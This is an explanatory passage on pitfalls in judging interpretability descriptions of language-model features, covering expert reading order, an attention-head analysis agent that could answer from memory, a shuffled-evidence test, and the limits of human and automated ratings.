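A well-phrased description can influence what a person sees in the texts. One DECODE expert usually read a summary of the descriptions before looking at the activating texts. For one feature, the summary was "missing", and the expert found few matches and rejected the description. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it, and reversed two other judgements in the same way. The other two experts formed their own hypotheses from the texts first, and Kim and colleagues did not see this problem with them. Three people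 are too few to prove that the order matters, but reading the texts first takes no extra effort.

Language models can also produce a plausible answer without using the evidence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what attention heads do in particular tasks. Its answers matched published human analyses fairly well. But for one well-known task, Claude could list the heads and their functions from memory. For another, it could guess an explanation close to the published one.

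To test how much the agent depended on its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly fell until the shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The agent may have relied on memory up to that point, or it may have recovered the pattern despite the noise. Memory can't fully explain its accuracy, because the sharp drop shows that it also depended on the results.

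Most SAE features have no published analysis for an explainer model to remember, but it could still guess from familiar topics. A comparable test would give the explainer the same texts with the activation marks moved to random words. If its description stays the same, it is probably summarising the texts and ignoring the activations.

### When the person is more likely to be wrong

Haklay and colleagues also found mistakes in the human analyses. Earlier researchers had called one attention head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts from the Pile, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. An automated score that penalised the agent for disagreeing with the published label would have been wrong. A label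 for an SAE feature can also be wrong if it is based on only a few texts.

A human judgement about a feature deserves less trust when the person has seen only the texts that activate it most strongly, or when the activations being judged are weak. In the intruder test, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower on the weakest activations than on the strongest, though still above chance.

Human ratings are also weak on specialised subjects. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers lack expert knowledge, so their ratings may favour simple descriptions over accurate technical ones. If a feature fires on a particular kind of legal clause or programming construct, a strong language model may well recognise the concept more reliably than a rater who has never seen it.

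People do better than automated scoring when the right answer is that there is no clear pattern. Automated scoring produced that answer far less readily than the DECODE experts did. Yet in the intruder test, people mostly found features more interpretable than Claude did, so human judges aren't simply stricter than models. How the two compare depends largely on whether people are judging a description or looking for any pattern at all.

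More opinions help to settle such cases, and Kim and colleagues recommend sending borderline features to several experts. New activations are better evidence, though. One of the DECODE experts asked for a way to type in a sentence and see whether the feature fires. With that, someone who thinks a description is too broad could write a text that fits it and check whether the feature stays inactive.
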